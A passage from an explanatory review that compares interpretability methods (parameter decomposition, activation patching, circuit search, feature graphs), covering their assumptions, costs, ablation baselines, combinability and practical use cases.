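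In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner tested ten ways of measuring which subcomponents belong together, using 20 published decompositions of small networks whose mechanisms are known. Grouping subcomponents that are important on the same inputs recovered the mechanisms with an average score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Grouping them by the similarity of their effects on the output scored −0.01. Grouping can evidently work well in networks like these, but the result depends heavily on the similarity measure.

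The method also assumes that the network uses only a few of its mechanisms on each input. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* calls this the central assumption. It is plausible for facts about particular athletes but less so for general skills that most text requires.

Researchers studying neurons have recently questioned whether MLP layers need learned units at all. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues that MLP neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. According to a summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. These tests used mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* goes further and argues that researchers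 misread the classic evidence for superposition. In one well-known image model, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture at least 99% were. Cammarata presents the general claim as a working hypothesis.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. In about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model promotes "John" both when a prompt is about the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. This neuron is easy to interpret because its output means the same thing each time, but it would be a poor target for an edit because ablating it could affect two unrelated facts. Shone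 and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

These results weaken the case for replacing neurons more than the case for replacing heads, because they concern MLP layers. Some of the clearest findings in the princess study are about attention roles spread over several heads, and a transformer has no built-in unit that corresponds to such a role.

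### Ablating weights instead of activations

The score of the name-completion circuit depended heavily on how Miller and colleagues did the ablations, partly because activation patching requires researchers to choose a substitute value. Braun and colleagues say their method avoids this choice because it operates on weights.

The equation for masking shows that this is only partly true. Fully ablating a subcomponent is the same as setting its activation to zero. If its activation is 3 on the princess prompt and 2 on the prince prompt, ablation removes all 3, while patching in the prince value removes only the 1 that is due to the change of prompt. Zero weight is therefore a baseline too, and raises the same question of interpretation as zeroing a head.

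Christensen and Smith point out that an attention head still moves information when none of its query or key subcomponents are active. Its attention scores are then all zero, so softmax makes the head attend equally to every available position. If a model uses a head to average over the whole prompt, the decomposition may mark nothing in the head's query and key matrices as important, even though the output depends on this averaging.

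Still, zero is a less arbitrary baseline for a subcomponent than for a head. A head's normal output may contain a large constant part that later layers rely on, and zeroing the head removes this along with any information about the prompt. Subcomponents, however, are trained so that removing those unnecessary for a given input, fully or partly, has little effect on the network's output. This makes the baseline part of the definition of the units, so researchers no longer have to choose one for each experiment, but a different baseline might have led to different units.

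### Starting without a behaviour

*CircuitTree* (2026), a paper on combining circuits, describes automated circuit discovery as choosing a metric and a dataset to define a behaviour, then patching to find the parts responsible for it. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* compares this to removing parts of a bicycle one by one to see whether it can still brake. The procedure finds the brakes only because somebody thought to test braking, and nobody can list all the behaviours worth testing in a large model.

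Parameter decomposition uses ordinary training text and is meant to preserve all the model's predictions, so it can find mechanisms nobody was looking for. For example, the princess study's emoticon subcomponents came from a general decomposition, and Braun and colleagues chose the editing task after noticing them.

Parameter decomposition still depends on a dataset and a metric, though, in this case general text and KL divergence. A computation that matters on one token in a million hardly affects the average divergence, so minimizing that average does little to make the method represent the computation well. Researchers looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour might do better with prompts written to trigger it.

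Parameter decomposition also needs a specific target when researchers use it to explain a specific prediction. To explain "her", Braun and colleagues had to train new importance values for that word alone, which took 2,000 steps. They also had to choose how strongly to penalise importance. They used a penalty of 0.09 for "her" and 0.05 for "his", so the sizes of the two graphs depend partly on these choices.

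The order of the steps still matters because a full decomposition fixes the units before the researcher picks a behaviour, so the researcher can't fit them to the desired explanation. Targeted decomposition takes much less compute, but it loses some of this protection because the target text determines how finely the method divides the mechanisms.

### Combining explanations

Each circuit search produces its own list of edges, and two circuits found separately are not guaranteed to work when combined. Circuits from a mechanistically faithful decomposition should work when combined, so researchers could build an explanation of the whole network one input at a time. Braun and colleagues consider this a central promise of parameter decomposition.

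Parameter decomposition has not yet been shown to produce explanations that can be combined across prompts. The decomposition of the princess model breaks down under long adversarial attacks, and Braun and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough for combining explanations. They don't report merging the graphs for "her" and "his" and running the merged graph on both prompts. That experiment would be easy, and it would be a more direct test of whether explanations can be combined than another measurement of adversarial loss.

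Ordinary circuits can sometimes be combined as well. *CircuitTree* builds a syllable classifier from circuits pruned from a speech model that classifies phonemes, the individual sounds of a language. It also cites earlier work that joined circuits for ten string-editing operations by combining their masks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that GPT-2 reuses much of one task's circuit for a related task. These results show that researchers can make progress on combining circuits without decomposing the weights, but they concern the reuse of parts for chosen tasks and do not show that explanations of arbitrary inputs can be combined.

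### Using the methods together

None of the four arguments removes the need for interventions. Goodfire itself divides reverse engineering into three steps: breaking a model into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. Parameter decomposition mainly addresses the first step, and circuit discovery techniques can help with the other two.

Researchers have already used subcomponents as units for ablation. Braun and colleagues removed individual subcomponents from the intact princess model, and Christensen and Smith did the same with directions in GPT-2 Small. The attribution graphs also trace direct effects between subcomponents, but they estimate these effects from gradients. None of these studies reports patching a subcomponent with its value from a matched prompt, which would work like this:

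1. Run the princess and prince prompts and record the activation of one subcomponent, such as the one in the fourth layer's value matrix that carries female gender.
2. Run the princess prompt again with this activation set to its prince value.
3. Measure the change in the logit of "her" minus the logit of "his".
4. Repeat the run, but let only one later subcomponent receive the change, to measure the effect along that path.

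This would give indirect and path-specific effects in the usual sense, with units defined by the network's weights. It would also avoid the zero baseline and the gradient errors that occur when attention is saturated.

Interventions that were not part of training can also test a decomposition. This is valuable because, as Christensen and Smith acknowledge, most evidence that their decompositions are faithful comes from ablations, which the method already uses in training. Patching in values from real prompts would be a more independent test.

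Mayner ran a similar check on the princess model, using ablation instead of patching. Mayner grouped the subcomponents into 1,024 clusters and selected clusters for two behaviours, closing brackets and choosing possessive pronouns. Mayner then ablated the selected clusters in the full model and, separately, ran the model with only those clusters on. On the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", ablating the selected clusters made "her" more than a million times less likely. Running them alone restored 99.9% of the difference in log-probability between the model with everything off and with everything on.

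These numbers look like strong evidence that the clusters are necessary and sufficient, but not that they are specific. For the clusters selected on the bracket prompts, disruption of unrelated text was severe, with an average KL divergence of more than 6. The clusters probably contain subcomponents that the model needs for nearly everything. The experiment was mainly meant to compare ways of grouping subcomponents, and it supports grouping by shared importance better than it supports any account of how the model chooses pronouns.

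Circuit discovery can also narrow down where to decompose. The main decomposition run on the princess model processed about 25 million passages and ran the model at least five times on each. The same number of model runs would be enough for more than 3,000 ACDC searches over the model's coarse graph, each using 100 prompt pairs. Such a search covers only connections between whole heads and layers, so its results are much less detailed. However, *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* reports that ACDC took 39 minutes on GPT-2 Small and ran out of memory on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Faster searches could find the few layers that matter for a behaviour in a large model, and a researcher could then decompose only the matrices in those layers. The University of Florida group has decomposed single matrices in models with up to 8 billion parameters,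 but did not use a circuit search to choose the matrices.

As a further shortcut, Braun and colleagues propose decomposing only the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, though they have not tested this. If it works, researchers could then use circuit methods to find which pieces of the difference cause a change in behaviour.

### The methods compared

Feature graphs in this table are attribution graphs that use transcoder features. The model sizes are the largest in the studies discussed so far.

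| | Activation patching | Automated circuit search | Feature graphs | Parameter decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | How much does this unit contribute to the difference between two prompts? | Which small set of units or edges reproduces a chosen behaviour? | Which features led to this output on this prompt? | Which pieces of the weights does the network need on each input? |
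| Main assumptions | Suitable units, prompts and metric | The same, and one mechanism for all the prompts | Transcoders follow the model's own steps; attention can be held fixed | Few mechanisms per input; rank-one pieces; zero as the baseline |
| Cost | One run per unit and prompt pair | From three passes per prompt pair to thousands of training steps | Training transcoders once per model, then a small cost per prompt | Training on billions of tokens, then more training for each prediction |
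| Largest model | 20 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters | Claude 3.5 Haiku (size not public) | 67 million for a whole model; 8 billion for single matrices |
| Typical failure | Misses backups and units that work only in combination | Finds a circuit that scores well but is incomplete or unstable | Omits why attention moved information, or skips steps | Breaks under strong attacks; gives different pieces in different runs |

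Applying a method to a large model does not necessarily explain the model. The 70-billion-parameter entry, for example, comes from a single study of modular arithmetic. Feature graphs also fail more badly when researchers try to describe a model's connections on all inputs at once, because of the interference weights that Turner and colleagues discuss.

### Three practical cases

Suppose a developer wants to know why a model with billions of parameters gives one kind of wrong answer. Circuit discovery is the better choice here, because the behaviour is already known and a full parameter decomposition of a model this size would be a research project in itself. The developer can write matched prompts, shortlist units with a gradient-based search such as EAP-IG, and patch those units in both directions. Patching them in groups as well is worthwhile, because backups may hide the effect of any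 single unit.

A different approach makes sense for a single strange output that nobody can explain, because it is hard to write a good corrupted prompt without a hypothesis. If someone has already trained transcoders for the model, a feature graph is a quick way to get ideas. If not, MLP neurons are a reasonable substitute for the features. The researcher should then change the suspected features or neurons in the original model and check the effect. If the graph leads to an attention head but doesn't show why the head attended where it did, patching the head's queries and keys separately can help.

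Targeted decomposition is worth trying first for removing a narrow piece of knowledge from a small model, since it has erased single completions with very few side effects. Before trusting the result, the researcher should rephrase the question, ask the model for related facts, and look for backup mechanisms in the part the method did not decompose. Training an ordinary low-rank adapter for comparison also makes sense. Adapters with enough training examples did better than the princess study's manual edit, so decomposition is most useful here when examples are scarce or when someone needs to know what the edit changed.
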